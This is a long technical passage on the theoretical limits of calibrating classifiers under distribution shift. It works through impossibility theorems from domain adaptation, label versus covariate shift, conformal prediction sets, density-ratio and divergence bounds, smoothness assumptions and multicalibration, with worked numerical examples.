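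Gupta and colleagues' proof of a related theorem shows where the limit comes from. It compares two worlds. In the first, the model is right with probability 0.5 at every input. The second contains only 100 million inputs drawn from the first, and whether the model is right on each one is recorded and fixed. In the second world c(x) is therefore 0 or 1 everywhere, so a valid interval has to contain the recorded result. A developer who draws 1,000 examples from the second world has about a 0.5% chance of seeing any input twice. Without a repeat, her data look exactly like data from the first world, so her method has to produce the same intervals as it would in the first.

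The developer can tell these two worlds apart with more data, unlike the always-right and always-wrong worlds for cartoons. With ten million examples, she would see about 500,000 repeated pairs in the second world and none in the first. But if the second world were built from a long enough list, she again couldn't tell them apart with that many examples. In any one world, unlimited data determine c(x) at almost every source input, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all worlds.

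The length of the intervals therefore depends heavily on how often inputs repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that when inputs take about M different values and there are n examples, the intervals can shrink towards zero length only if M is much smaller than n². The shortest possible length then scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With a million possible inputs and 100,000 examples, this scale is 0.1, even though the data contain fewer than a tenth of the inputs. Knowing the exact distribution of the inputs does not improve the bound, because the difficulty comes entirely from the labels.

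A hospital form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a large hospital can measure how often predictions are correct for each common combination. Digital photographs are also finite in number, but two users almost never submit the same one, so for this purpose they behave like continuous inputs.

Lee and Barber's method learns from the repeats. When an input has two labels, their statistic reduces to a simple product. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for two independent results at x, each 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

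E[(Z₁ − s(x)) · (Z₂ − s(x)) | X = x] = (s(x) − c(x))²

The product, averaged over inputs, estimates how far the model is from pointwise calibration, without any assumption about how c varies. It is 0.04 for the cat and dog model, although that model's calibration error is zero. But the developer needs two independent labels for the same input. Two annotators might supply them for an ambiguous photograph, but a patient's illness has only one outcome to record.

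Barber's result limits what a developer can guarantee, but the developer's estimates may still be accurate. If c satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning its rate of change is bounded, averaging the results of nearby examples gives an error of order n^(−1/(2+d)) for n examples with d-dimensional inputs. Ignoring constants, a million examples give an error of 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten. The rate improves if the data lie near a surface of lower dimension or if a simple parametric formula for c is correct. But the developer has to know that such a condition holds before attaching a short, valid interval to the estimate, because an interval that must remain valid for irregular functions cannot become short just because the true function is smooth. The same difficulty affects other features of the outcome at a given input. For example, *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*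 (2021) finds that estimating a conditional median without assumptions is as hard as predicting the outcome itself.

### Calibration by groups

Even ordinary calibration, which averages over inputs of equal confidence, has this limit when confidence varies continuously. Gupta and colleagues consider recalibration methods that never map two confidences to the same value, such as temperature scaling with two classes. Their only assumption about the inputs is that the model's confidences can be spread so that no single value has positive probability, which is possible for any model whose outputs fill an interval. Each confidence level then contains at most one example, as each input did before.

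It has been proved that methods such as temperature scaling cannot guarantee calibration for every model and distribution, even with unlimited examples. A guarantee that must hold for 90% of new inputs cannot promise a gap between confidence and accuracy of less than 0.2. Temperature scaling still achieves large improvements on image benchmarks, but these depend on properties of the networks and data that the method does not check.

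Grouping the confidences into a fixed number of bins avoids the problem because each bin collects many examples. Suppose there are ten bins, and one contains 1,000 labeled predictions, 80% of them right. The bound of Gupta and colleagues, set to hold for all bins at once with probability 90%, puts that bin's true accuracy within 0.06 of the observed accuracy. With 10,000 predictions, it is within 0.015. But this is accuracy on the source's mix of inputs, and binning by confidence puts the daylight and night photographs in the same bin.

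The guarantee applies to any fixed division of the inputs into finitely many regions, so the developer can also divide them by lighting. The model then gives confidences of about 1.0 by day and 0.6 at night, and it stays calibrated however the target mixes the two groups. It can still be miscalibrated if the mix changes within a group, for instance if night photographs are mostly floodlit in the source but mostly moonlit in the target. Dividing further protects against more shifts but leaves fewer labels in each region. Multicalibration extends this idea by requiring calibration on each of many overlapping groups.

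A method can protect only a limited number of groups. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study this limit in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a numerical outcome with a stated probability. They imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. If a clinic near a university then adopts the same ranges, they may be wrong for most of its patients.

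No useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that, without assumptions, intervals with this guarantee have infinite expected length at almost every input whose own probability is zero. They therefore ask for 95% coverage only within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Restricting the source to any one of these groups gives a target, just as restricting it to D gave the target in the proof above.

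A crude way to satisfy this weaker demand is to use intervals that miss only 0.5% of outcomes overall. Even if all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the patients, the miss rate there is 5%. This makes the intervals much wider for everyone. Barber and colleagues prove that when no single input has positive probability, no method that protects every such group can do essentially better.

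Protecting every group is difficult because "every" includes groups that nobody would think to define. Protection becomes practical if the developer restricts the groups to a simple family, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For distance-based groups like these, which are balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest protected group, their method produces intervals close to the best of their kind. When the VC dimension exceeds about twice the total number of examples, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is again no better than the crude solution. A developer can therefore protect a model against many changes in the mix of inputs, but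 she has to decide in advance which kinds of groups may become more common.

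## The impossibility theorems of domain adaptation and what they say about calibration

Domain adaptation means building a classifier for a target distribution from labels collected on a source distribution. Theorists usually assume the learner also has unlabeled target inputs, which is more than the developer in the last two sections had. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined which assumptions are then enough for success and found that assuming covariate shift adds almost nothing. Their theorems are about a classifier's errors, but they limit calibration too, because anyone who could calibrate a model on the target could estimate its error rate there.

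The learner receives m labeled examples from the source and n unlabeled inputs from the target, and outputs a classifier that assigns every input to class 0 or class 1. Ben-David and colleagues compare this classifier with a fixed family H of classifiers, for example all those that split the inputs with a straight line. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its target error rate exceeds that of the best classifier in H by at most ε. An assumption suffices if one learner succeeds on every pair of distributions that satisfies it, for any ε and δ, once m and n are large enough.

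### An upper bound on the target error

Two conditions together do suffice, by an earlier theorem that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) present in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. One is that the input distributions are close, as measured by

d = 2 · sup_A |P_S(A) − P_T(A)|

where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. Suppose the inputs are numbers and H contains the threshold classifiers, which answer 1 below some value t and 0 from t upwards. Two of these disagree only between their thresholds, so d compares how much probability the source and target put on each interval. Differences that no interval picks up do not count.

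The other condition is that one classifier in H does well on both distributions, so that the joint error

λ = min_{h in H} [err_S(h) + err_T(h)]

is small. For every classifier h in H, the theorem then gives

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d/2 + λ

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). By the definition of d, the probability that they disagree is at most d/2 larger on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. The same argument with source and target exchanged gives the reverse bound, so the two error rates of h differ by at most d/2 + λ.

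A developer can estimate d from unlabeled data. With n inputs from each distribution, the estimate adds a term 4√((2V log(2n) + log(2/δ))/n) to the bound, where V is the VC dimension of H. For thresholds V is 1, and at 95% confidence the term is 0.19 with 10,000 inputs and 0.02 with a million. But λ depends on target labels, so she has to assume its value. Terms that cannot be estimated are common in the field. Redko and colleagues mark about two thirds of the bounds in their survey as containing one.

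The bound already applies to a simple learner that picks the classifier with the lowest source error and ignores the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a learner that uses the target inputs would still need both conditions under covariate shift.

### Odd and even points

The first example uses points on a line. In a version with the whole numbers from 0 to 11, the source puts probability 1/6 on each odd number, all in class 0, and the target puts 1/6 on each even number, all in class 1. H contains the thresholds. Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both distributions, so no input has two different label probabilities.

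The input distributions are close. The counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so d is 2/6, or 1/3. But no threshold has low error on both distributions. A threshold just above 0 classifies all the odd numbers correctly but only one even number, for a joint error of 5/6. Each time a higher threshold classifies another even number correctly, it misclassifies another odd number, so the joint error never falls below 5/6.

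A learner that minimises source error answers 0 everywhere. It makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target input. The bound gives 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is exactly its target error. With 1,000 numbers of each kind, d falls to 0.002 and λ rises to 0.999, and the classifier is still wrong on every target input. (The paper's constants differ from these by small factors, which do not affect the argument.)

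### Covariate shift with only one of the two conditions

The example shows one learner failing. To cover every learner, Ben-David and colleagues keep the same source and target inputs and consider two worlds, one where every even number belongs to class 1 and one where every even number belongs to class 0. This is the same construction as the always-right and always-wrong worlds, except that the learner now also sees the target inputs.

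Those inputs do not help, because they are the same in both worlds. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its answer at each even number is wrong in exactly one of the worlds, so its two target error rates sum to 1. Every possible sample therefore leads to an error of at least 1/2 in at least one world. Since each sample has the same probability in both, there is a world in which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any m and n. In each world, though, some threshold classifier makes no errors on the target, so the only difficulty is knowing which one to choose.

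This is their Theorem 2, which states that covariate shift together with a small d does not suffice. It holds for every family H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, so it covers any family of finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many inputs.

Theorem 1 gives the same result for covariate shift together with a small λ. Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The source spreads its probability evenly, and its inputs belong to class 1 up to 0.7 and to class 0 between 0.7 and 0.9. Between 0.9 and 1, the source uses only the odd points of a fine grid, all in class 1. The target puts all its probability on the even points of that grid, which belong to class 1 in one world and to class 0 in the other.

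In each world, some threshold has fairly low error on both distributions. If the target inputs belong to class 1, answering 1 everywhere has an error of 0.2 on the source and 0 on the target. If they belong to class 0, a threshold at 0.7 has an error of 0.1 on the source and 0 on the target. So λ is at most 0.2, and narrower stretches make it arbitrarily small. But the input distributions are far apart, since the last tenth has probability 0.1 under the source and 1 under the target. The learner again sees the same data in both worlds, and its two target errors sum to 1.

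When both conditions hold, the upper bound guarantees that the learner succeeds, without assuming covariate shift. When either is missing, the learner can fail even under covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition and is redundant once both hold. Their conclusion concerns the worst case over all pairs of distributions, so the assumption may still help a developer who also knows that the source covers the target.

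### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

A popular remedy weights each labeled source example so that the weighted inputs resemble the target's. Ben-David and colleagues compare two problems, one where this helps and one where it hurts. In both, the source is uniform between 0 and 1, with class 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and class 1 elsewhere, and the target is uniform between 0.9 and 1. Without weights, the best threshold on the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. Reweighting discards everything below 0.9, and the remaining examples all belong to class 1, so the learner predicts class 1 everywhere.

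| True class of the target inputs | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The learner has the same information in both rows, so it cannot tell whether reweighting will help or hurt. However, covariate shift fails in the second row, because source inputs above 0.9 belong to class 1 while target inputs in the same range belong to class 0. A developer who trusts covariate shift would rule that row out and would be right to reweight.

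Both rows of the example satisfy covariate shift if the source uses only the odd points above 0.9 and the target only the even ones. A method that matches the two distributions by comparing intervals, as Ben-David and colleagues consider, still shifts the weight to the odd points and still learns to answer 1. But now the source does not cover the target, and the density ratio w(x) does not exist at the even points. Reweighting therefore fails in these examples because either covariate shift or overlap is missing, and a developer who has both avoids this failure if she has enough data.

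### How much data overlap requires

Ben-David and colleagues regard the disjoint supports as a convenience, noting that the examples would behave the same way if every point had a tiny probability under both distributions. This is true for a given amount of data. If the source puts a total probability of one in a billion on the even points, a million labeled examples have only a 0.1% chance of including any of them, and without one the learner is in the same position as with disjoint supports. With unlimited source data, it would eventually see each even point and its label. Tiny overlap therefore turns an identification problem into an estimation problem, which may be just as hopeless in practice.

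They also observe that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely occurs in both samples. Without a shared input, the two samples are consistent with covariate shift whatever their labels.

Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under covariate shift, with a very strong relation between source and target and a small family of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the target.

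A simplified case shows why. There are a trillion possible inputs, and a fair coin decides the class of each. The source draws from all of them equally. The target draws only from one class, but the learner does not know which. H contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", so one of them is perfect on the target. The source covers the target, and w(x) is at most about 2.

The learner finds out which classifier is right as soon as one target input matches a labeled source input. With a trillion possible inputs, the expected number of matches between m source and n target examples is mn divided by a trillion. For 100,000 examples of each kind it is 0.01, so the learner is almost always guessing. Ten million of each would give about 100 matches, but only 0.01 if there were ten quadrillion possible inputs.

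Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of the large sample can be unlabeled target inputs, with only as many source labels as the VC dimension ordinarily requires. In the simplified case, 1,000 labels and ten billion target inputs would give about ten coincidences.

A model that always answers 1 with confidence 0.5 is calibrated on this source. On the target it is either always right or always wrong, so its calibration error is 0.5. If no points appear in both the source and target samples, a developer who knows how the target was built can tell that the confidence should change, but not in which direction.

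### Two kinds of shift that fit the same data

The theorems so far keep covariate shift and vary the labels at inputs that are absent or rare in the source. Garg and colleagues instead let the label probabilities change at any input. Proposition 1 of their paper gives the condition for identifying the accuracy of every classifier, which is that the assumptions leave a single candidate for P_T(Y | X).

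If only one candidate remains, it determines the accuracy of every classifier. Suppose instead that two remain. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever the second gives it the higher probability. This classifier is wrong more often under the first candidate than under the second. Both candidates fit the data, so the data do not determine its accuracy. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift (Corollary 1).

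The hospital example was a case of this. Another example with a single yes-or-no input shows how accuracy and calibration can diverge. In the source, the two classes are equally common, and x = 1 has probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0. Class 1 therefore has probability 0.8 when x = 1 and 0.2 when x = 0. In the target, 68% of inputs have x = 1. Under covariate shift, the class probabilities given x stay the same.

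Under label shift, the probabilities of class 1 given x change. If π is the share of class 1 in the target, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) must equal 0.68, which gives π = 0.8. The share of target inputs that have x = 1 and belong to class 1 is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the probability of class 1 given x = 1 is 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94. The share that have x = 0 and belong to class 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the probability of class 1 given x = 0 is 0.16/0.32 = 0.50.

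| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 when x = 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Probability of class 1 when x = 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of "always answer 1" | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of "answer 1 if x = 1, otherwise 0" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error of that second model, with confidences 0.81 and 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

For "always answer 1" the accuracy depends on the kind of shift, as the proposition predicts for some classifier. For the model that follows x, it is 0.8 under both. Proposition 1 allows this, because it is about all classifiers together, and the accuracy of a particular one may be identified even when P_T(Y | X) is not. (Garg and colleagues state that in their own example, with two normal distributions, the two errors differ for every classifier. Their derivation contains a sign error. If the source classes are equally common and the threshold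 lies halfway between the two means, the errors are equal. The corollary stands, since other classifiers do differ.)

The last row matters most for calibration. A model that gives both inputs confidence 0.8 is calibrated under either kind of shift, because its accuracy is 0.8 under both. But under label shift it is right 94% of the time at one input and 50% at the other, and these differences from 0.8 cancel only because the two confidences are equal. If training leaves the confidences at 0.81 for x = 1 and 0.79 for x = 0, the calibration error is 0.01 under covariate shift and 0.18 under label shift, while the accuracy is still 0.8 under both. So a developer can know a model's exact accuracy on the target and still not know whether it is calibrated there.

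### Prediction sets

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to prediction sets. In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) considers a developer who has labeled readings from one sensor and unlabeled readings from both that sensor and a second one. The developer must supply prediction sets for the second sensor and wants them to contain the true class with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the relation between inputs and labels. By Theorem 3.1, the sets must then contain at least (1 − α)K of the K classes on average in the worst case. With 100 classes and α = 0.1, that is 90 classes.

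The worst case in the proof is a target whose labels are uniformly random and unrelated to the inputs. A set that lists k of the K classes then contains the true one with probability k/K, so the average size must be at least (1 − α)K. Read literally, the theorem is weak, because even a developer who knew everything about the distribution would need sets this large.

Under unrestricted joint shift, the same calculation gives a stronger result. Uniformly random target labels are compatible with any source data and any target inputs. A method whose sets depend only on those data must produce the same sets whether the labels are random or the model is right on every target input. If it guarantees 90% coverage when the labels are random, it also lists 90 of the 100 classes when the model is always right and one class would be enough.

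Proposition 2 of *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* puts a number on the needless entries in its example of two indistinguishable targets, where the sets must cover each class separately. The targets differ only in whether a class c occupies a region A of the inputs. Let m be the target probability of A, and let θ be the share of class c that lies in A when the class does occupy it. A method that misses at most a fraction α of class c can omit c from at most a fraction α/θ of the inputs in A. When no member of c lies there, its entries for c add at least

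β = m(θ − α)/θ

to the average size of the sets. If A holds 30% of the target inputs and 75% of the class, and α is 0.1, then β is 0.26. One class then adds about a quarter of an entry to the average set, which is costly where most sets would otherwise hold a single class. The paper is explicit that the result does not exclude guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a bounded density ratio, because these assumptions remove one of the two targets from consideration.

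### From accuracy to confidence

All of these results except the ones on prediction sets concern accuracy or learning. To apply them to confidence, fix a model's predictions and let s be any confidence function for them. Among target inputs at confidence v, a fraction g_T(v) of the predictions is right, so

|E_T[s(X)] − acc_T| = |E_T[s(X) − g_T(s(X))]| ≤ CE_T

where acc_T is the model's accuracy on the target. The average confidence therefore misses the accuracy by at most the calibration error. A developer with target inputs can compute the average confidence without any labels. If she had a method that always calibrated the model on the target to within 0.02, she could read off its accuracy to within 0.02.

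Calibration therefore can't be guaranteed when accuracy can't be estimated. Suppose that two worlds produce the same source data and target inputs, but the model's target accuracy differs between them by Δ. The average confidence is the same in both, so the calibration errors sum to at least Δ and one of them is at least Δ/2. For "always answer 1" in the table, Δ is 0.19, and no choice of confidences keeps the calibration error below 0.096 under both kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues also point out that some published methods for estimating target accuracy from confidence are consistent only if the model is calibrated on the target.

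The impossibility theorems about learning extend to calibration with one more step. Suppose a method could calibrate every classifier in H on the target with an error of at most κ. A learner could then estimate each classifier's accuracy to within κ and choose the classifier with the highest estimate, whose target error would exceed the best in H by at most 2κ. In the constructions of Ben-David and colleagues, the best classifier makes no errors on the target, yet every learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. So no method can keep κ below 1/4 with probability above 1/2 in both worlds. For "always answer 1" on the even points, the direct two-worlds argument gives the better constant of 1/2, as it did for the cartoons.

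The reduction does not work in the other direction. As the table showed, knowing a model's accuracy does not settle its calibration. A developer who may change the predictions can also achieve calibration without learning, because a fair coin toss with confidence 0.5 is calibrated in every two-class problem. The coin's error is 1/2, the level that Theorems 1 and 2 show cannot be improved on.

### Where the theorems reach further than the calibration claim, and where they fall short

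The claim about calibration concerned a developer who has only source data. For inputs that the source never covers, the theorems extend it to a developer who also has unlimited unlabeled target inputs. They also extend it to shifts that look mild, because Theorem 2 allows the source and target distributions to give arbitrarily close probabilities to every set of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. A developer who compares these probabilities and finds no difference has therefore not shown that her model is still calibrated.

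The theorems add little for inputs that the source covers. The cat and dog model fails when the mix of daylight and night photographs changes, even if none of the inputs are new or rare. The developer cannot foresee this failure because she has no target inputs. A learner in domain adaptation has them, so the example is not an impossibility for that learner. The claim about source data alone is therefore broader in this respect than anything the 2010 theorems imply.

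The theory's positive results guarantee a low target error when the source error, d and λ are all small, but they don't guarantee calibration. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the model always answers 1. On 98% of source inputs, its confidence is 1 and it is always right. On the other 2%, its confidence is 0.5 and it is right on half of them, a group we can call C. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on the source.

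Suppose the target consists entirely of group C. Covariate shift holds and the source covers the target. The two classifiers in H disagree either everywhere or nowhere, so d is 0, and λ is 0.01. The bound limits the target error to 0.02, and the model makes no errors. But its confidence is 0.5 on every input, so its calibration error is 0.5. The distance d compares the distributions only on sets where classifiers in H disagree, and the model's confidence can vary in ways that no such set captures. With a richer family, d would reflect the shift, but it would be large, and the bound would guarantee little.

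The model in this example is underconfident, but the bound does limit overconfidence. At any confidence level v, the excess v − g_T(v) is at most 1 − g_T(v), the model's error rate at that level. Averaged over the target, overconfidence can therefore contribute no more to the calibration error than the model's target error rate, which is at most err_S + d/2 + λ. For a hospital that worries mainly about confident mistakes, limiting overconfidence may be more useful than limiting underconfidence. The limit still depends on λ, which the hospital would need target labels to measure.

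## Assuming the shift is bounded

A hospital that passes its model to a neighbouring hospital does not expect the target to consist entirely of inputs that the model gets wrong, although unrestricted shift allows this. Developers can turn such expectations into assumptions before they see any target data. They can limit how much more common any input becomes, how far the whole target distribution lies from the source, or how fast the correctness rate changes between inputs. They can also name the kinds of reweighting they expect.

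### A cap on the density ratio

Suppose that covariate shift holds and the model is calibrated on the source. Among inputs with confidence v, let w_v(x) be how much more likely input x is under the target than under the source, and suppose that w_v(x) never exceeds a number Γ. The target accuracy at this level is a reweighted average of c, so

g_T(v) = E_S[w_v(X) c(X) | s(X) = v] ≤ Γ · E_S[c(X) | s(X) = v] = Γv

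The same step applied to the error rate 1 − c(x) gives 1 − g_T(v) ≤ Γ(1 − v). Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1,

max(0, 1 − Γ(1 − v)) ≤ g_T(v) ≤ min(1, Γv)

| Cap Γ | Target accuracy at confidence 0.5 | At confidence 0.9 | At confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |

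A model calibrated on the source is wrong on one in ten of its source predictions at confidence 0.9. If the shift makes those wrong predictions ten times as common, every target prediction at that confidence is wrong, so a cap of 10 on the shift gives no information about target accuracy there.

The bounds are widest when the model is always right on some inputs and always wrong on others. At the cat and dog model's confidence of 0.8, the formula with Γ = 5 allows any target accuracy, although no mix of daylight and night photographs brings the accuracy below 0.6. If the developer knew c(x), she could average it over the worst 1/Γ of the source inputs at that level to get the exact lower limit on target accuracy. But she could then set each confidence to c(x) and would not need a bound.

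A cap on the overall density ratio w(x) is a different assumption, because it does not limit the accuracy at any one confidence level. Suppose 10% of source inputs have confidence 0.9, and the model is always wrong on a tenth of these, or 1% of all inputs. With an overall cap of 2, the target can put 2% of its probability on that 1% and none on the other inputs with confidence 0.9, so the accuracy at that confidence is 0. This contributes only 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 to the calibration error, because few target inputs have that confidence.

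An overall cap does limit the calibration error as a whole. Each level v contributes the absolute value of E_S[w(X)(v − c(X))], taken over the inputs at that level. On a calibrated source, the inputs with c(x) above v exactly balance those with c(x) below it, so each side accounts for half of the average of |v − c(X)|. A weight between 0 and Γ can at most remove one side and multiply the other by Γ. Therefore

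CE_T ≤ (Γ/2) · E_S|s(X) − c(X)|

The last factor measures how far the model is from pointwise calibration. In the table of ten predictions at the start, it is 0.16. A target made up of inputs 4, 5, 9 and 10 has a density ratio of 2.5, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the calibration error on those four inputs.

Small errors in the cap reduce the lower limit on accuracy only slightly. At confidence 0.9, the limit falls by 0.1 for each unit by which Γ was underestimated. If 5% of the target inputs at that confidence exceed a cap of 2, perhaps because the source never contained them, the model may be wrong on all of them, and the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

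Γ is harder to know. The cap applies to every combination of features, so an administrator can't establish it just by knowing that no age group will be more than twice as common at the new hospital. Suppose a form has 100 independent yes-or-no questions, and the share of "yes" answers to each rises from 50% to 55%. The density ratio for a patient who answers "yes" to all of them is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. The derivation of the lower limit needs only a weaker assumption, that the model's mistakes at confidence v, taken together, do not become more than Γ times as common. But assuming this is close to assuming the calibration result that the developer wants to establish.

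### Divergence balls and robust prediction sets

The ratio of 13,800 belongs to an input that almost never occurs, so an average measure of the shift may describe it better than the maximum. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, which have the form

D_f = E_S[f(w)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 this is the chi-square divergence, half the variance of the density ratio. For the form with 100 questions it is only 0.85. The developer chooses a radius ρ and protects against every target whose divergence from the source is at most ρ. This set of targets is a divergence ball. Here w is the ratio for inputs and labels together, so the ball also contains joint shifts.

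The method builds on conformal prediction, a standard way of constructing prediction sets. The developer takes labeled examples that the model did not train on, scores how badly the true class fits each one, for instance by −log of the model's probability for that class, and finds a threshold that 90% of the scores fall below. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose score is below the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution, the set contains the true class with probability about 90%.

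The robust version raises the threshold. Whether a set contains the true class is a yes-or-no event, so only its probability matters. Let β be this probability on the source and z the probability on the target. Any target in the ball must satisfy

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

because grouping outcomes into "covered" and "not covered" cannot increase a divergence. The smallest z that satisfies this is the worst-case coverage g(β). For the chi-square divergence, as long as the result is not negative,

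g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

(The paper prints this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but for that f the formula should not include the factor 2.) The developer then finds the β for which g(β) = 0.9 and sets the threshold at the β quantile of the source scores.

| Radius ρ | Worst coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Source coverage needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
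| 1 | 47.6% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the threshold depends on the top half per cent of scores, which is five examples out of a thousand.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that if the true divergence is at most ρ, coverage falls short of 90% by at most a constant divided by n + 1, where n is the number of labeled examples. A small correction to the threshold removes the shortfall. If the true divergence is larger than ρ, coverage declines gradually. For example, sets built for ρ = 0.1 still cover at least 87% when the true divergence is 0.2.

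The same function bounds accuracy, since whether a prediction is right is also a yes-or-no event. If the distribution of target inputs and labels at confidence 0.9 is within a chi-square radius of 0.1 of the corresponding source distribution, target accuracy at that confidence is at least 0.77.

Their experiments used new versions of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by following the original recipes. Ordinary sets covered 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. The robust sets consistently covered more and were not substantially larger. However, these reconstructions are mild shifts, and a radius wide enough for photographs and cartoons would require much larger sets.

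Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius using variation within the source data. They sample directions in the input space and, along each one, find the slab (the region between two parallel planes) with the worst coverage among those containing at least a share δ of the examples. They then raise the threshold until coverage is adequate in the worst slab for most directions, and compute the radius that corresponds to this threshold. Restricting the source to such a slab gives a density ratio of at most 1/δ, so a δ of one third protects against subgroups becoming up to three times as common. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the present data vary, but they call the procedure heuristic and leave the right level of robustness as an open question.

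Protecting against every joint shift in a ball can make prediction sets larger than necessary. *Robust Validation* does not distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the label probabilities. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats the two separately to obtain smaller prediction sets.

The theorems of Cauchois and colleagues require f(t)/t to grow without limit, which makes the divergence infinite if the target contains inputs that the source does not. A bound on the total variation distance r, the largest difference between an event's probability under the source and under the target, allows such inputs. For example, a target that consists of 5% cartoons and otherwise matches the source has r = 0.05. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on robust planning, gives the worst-case coverage for this distance as max(β − r, 0). Coverage therefore drops by at most r,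 and with r = 0.1 the developer can guarantee 90% coverage on the target only with sets that have 100% coverage on the source.

A similar bound holds for calibration, even under joint shift. The calibration error adds up, over confidence levels, the absolute average of the confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This difference is never larger than 1 in size. Moving from source to target adds probability r in some places and removes r in others, so

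CE_T ≤ CE_S + 2r

This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the bound needs the source and target to differ only slightly on every event, including events that involve the labels. Nobody can verify that before seeing the target. In the example of odd and even numbers, the source and target were close only on intervals, and their total variation distance is 1.

### Smoothness of the correctness rate

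Divergence balls ignore how similar two inputs are, so a cartoon costs as much as a slightly blurred photograph if neither occurs in the source. A smoothness assumption uses the distance between inputs instead. Suppose the correctness rate changes by at most L per unit of distance. For an input x at distance δ from a source input x₀,

c(x₀) − Lδ ≤ c(x) ≤ c(x₀) + Lδ

and c(x) also lies between 0 and 1. If L is 0.1 and the model is right 90% of the time at x₀, its correctness rate is between 0.7 and 1 at distance 2. By distance 9 it can be anything. This assumption applies to inputs outside the source's support, where the density ratio does not exist. A developer who knows c(x₀) and uses it as the confidence at x has an error there of at most Lδ, whereas without the assumption the two-worlds bound of 1/2 applies.

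The assumption is about the model as well as the labels, because c can jump where the model's prediction changes. If pictures near the model's boundary between "cat" and "dog" are cats 80% of the time, c is 0.8 on the "cat" side and 0.2 on the "dog" side. The developer can avoid this by assuming instead that the label probabilities are smooth and computing c from them and the model's known predictions.

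The conclusions depend on the choice of distance measure. Suppose again that every cat in the source is indoors and every dog is outdoors, and that the probability of "cat" changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. By one measure, a new picture of a cat in a garden is at distance 1 from the nearest indoor cat and 1.5 from the nearest outdoor dog, so its probability of being a cat is between 0.5 and 0.75. Another measure gives more weight to the background and swaps the two distances, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5. Both measures can fit the source data equally well, but the first favors "cat" and the second favors "dog".

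Dense source data can refute a proposed L by showing that the label probabilities change faster than L allows somewhere on the support, but they cannot show that L holds outside it. If the true rate of change is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the error at distance 2 grows by at most 0.04. But a sudden change just beyond the support, such as a new disease with familiar symptoms, can completely invalidate the bound for the inputs it affects.

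### Multicalibration

A developer may know how the mix of inputs could change but not by how much. For example, she might expect a different share of night photographs or older patients. Multicalibration protects a model against a family of such changes at once.

Let R be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the form that Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, adopt, a model is multicalibrated over a family W of weight functions h, with tolerance α, if

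|E_S[h(X, s(X)) · (R − s(X))]| ≤ α for every h in W

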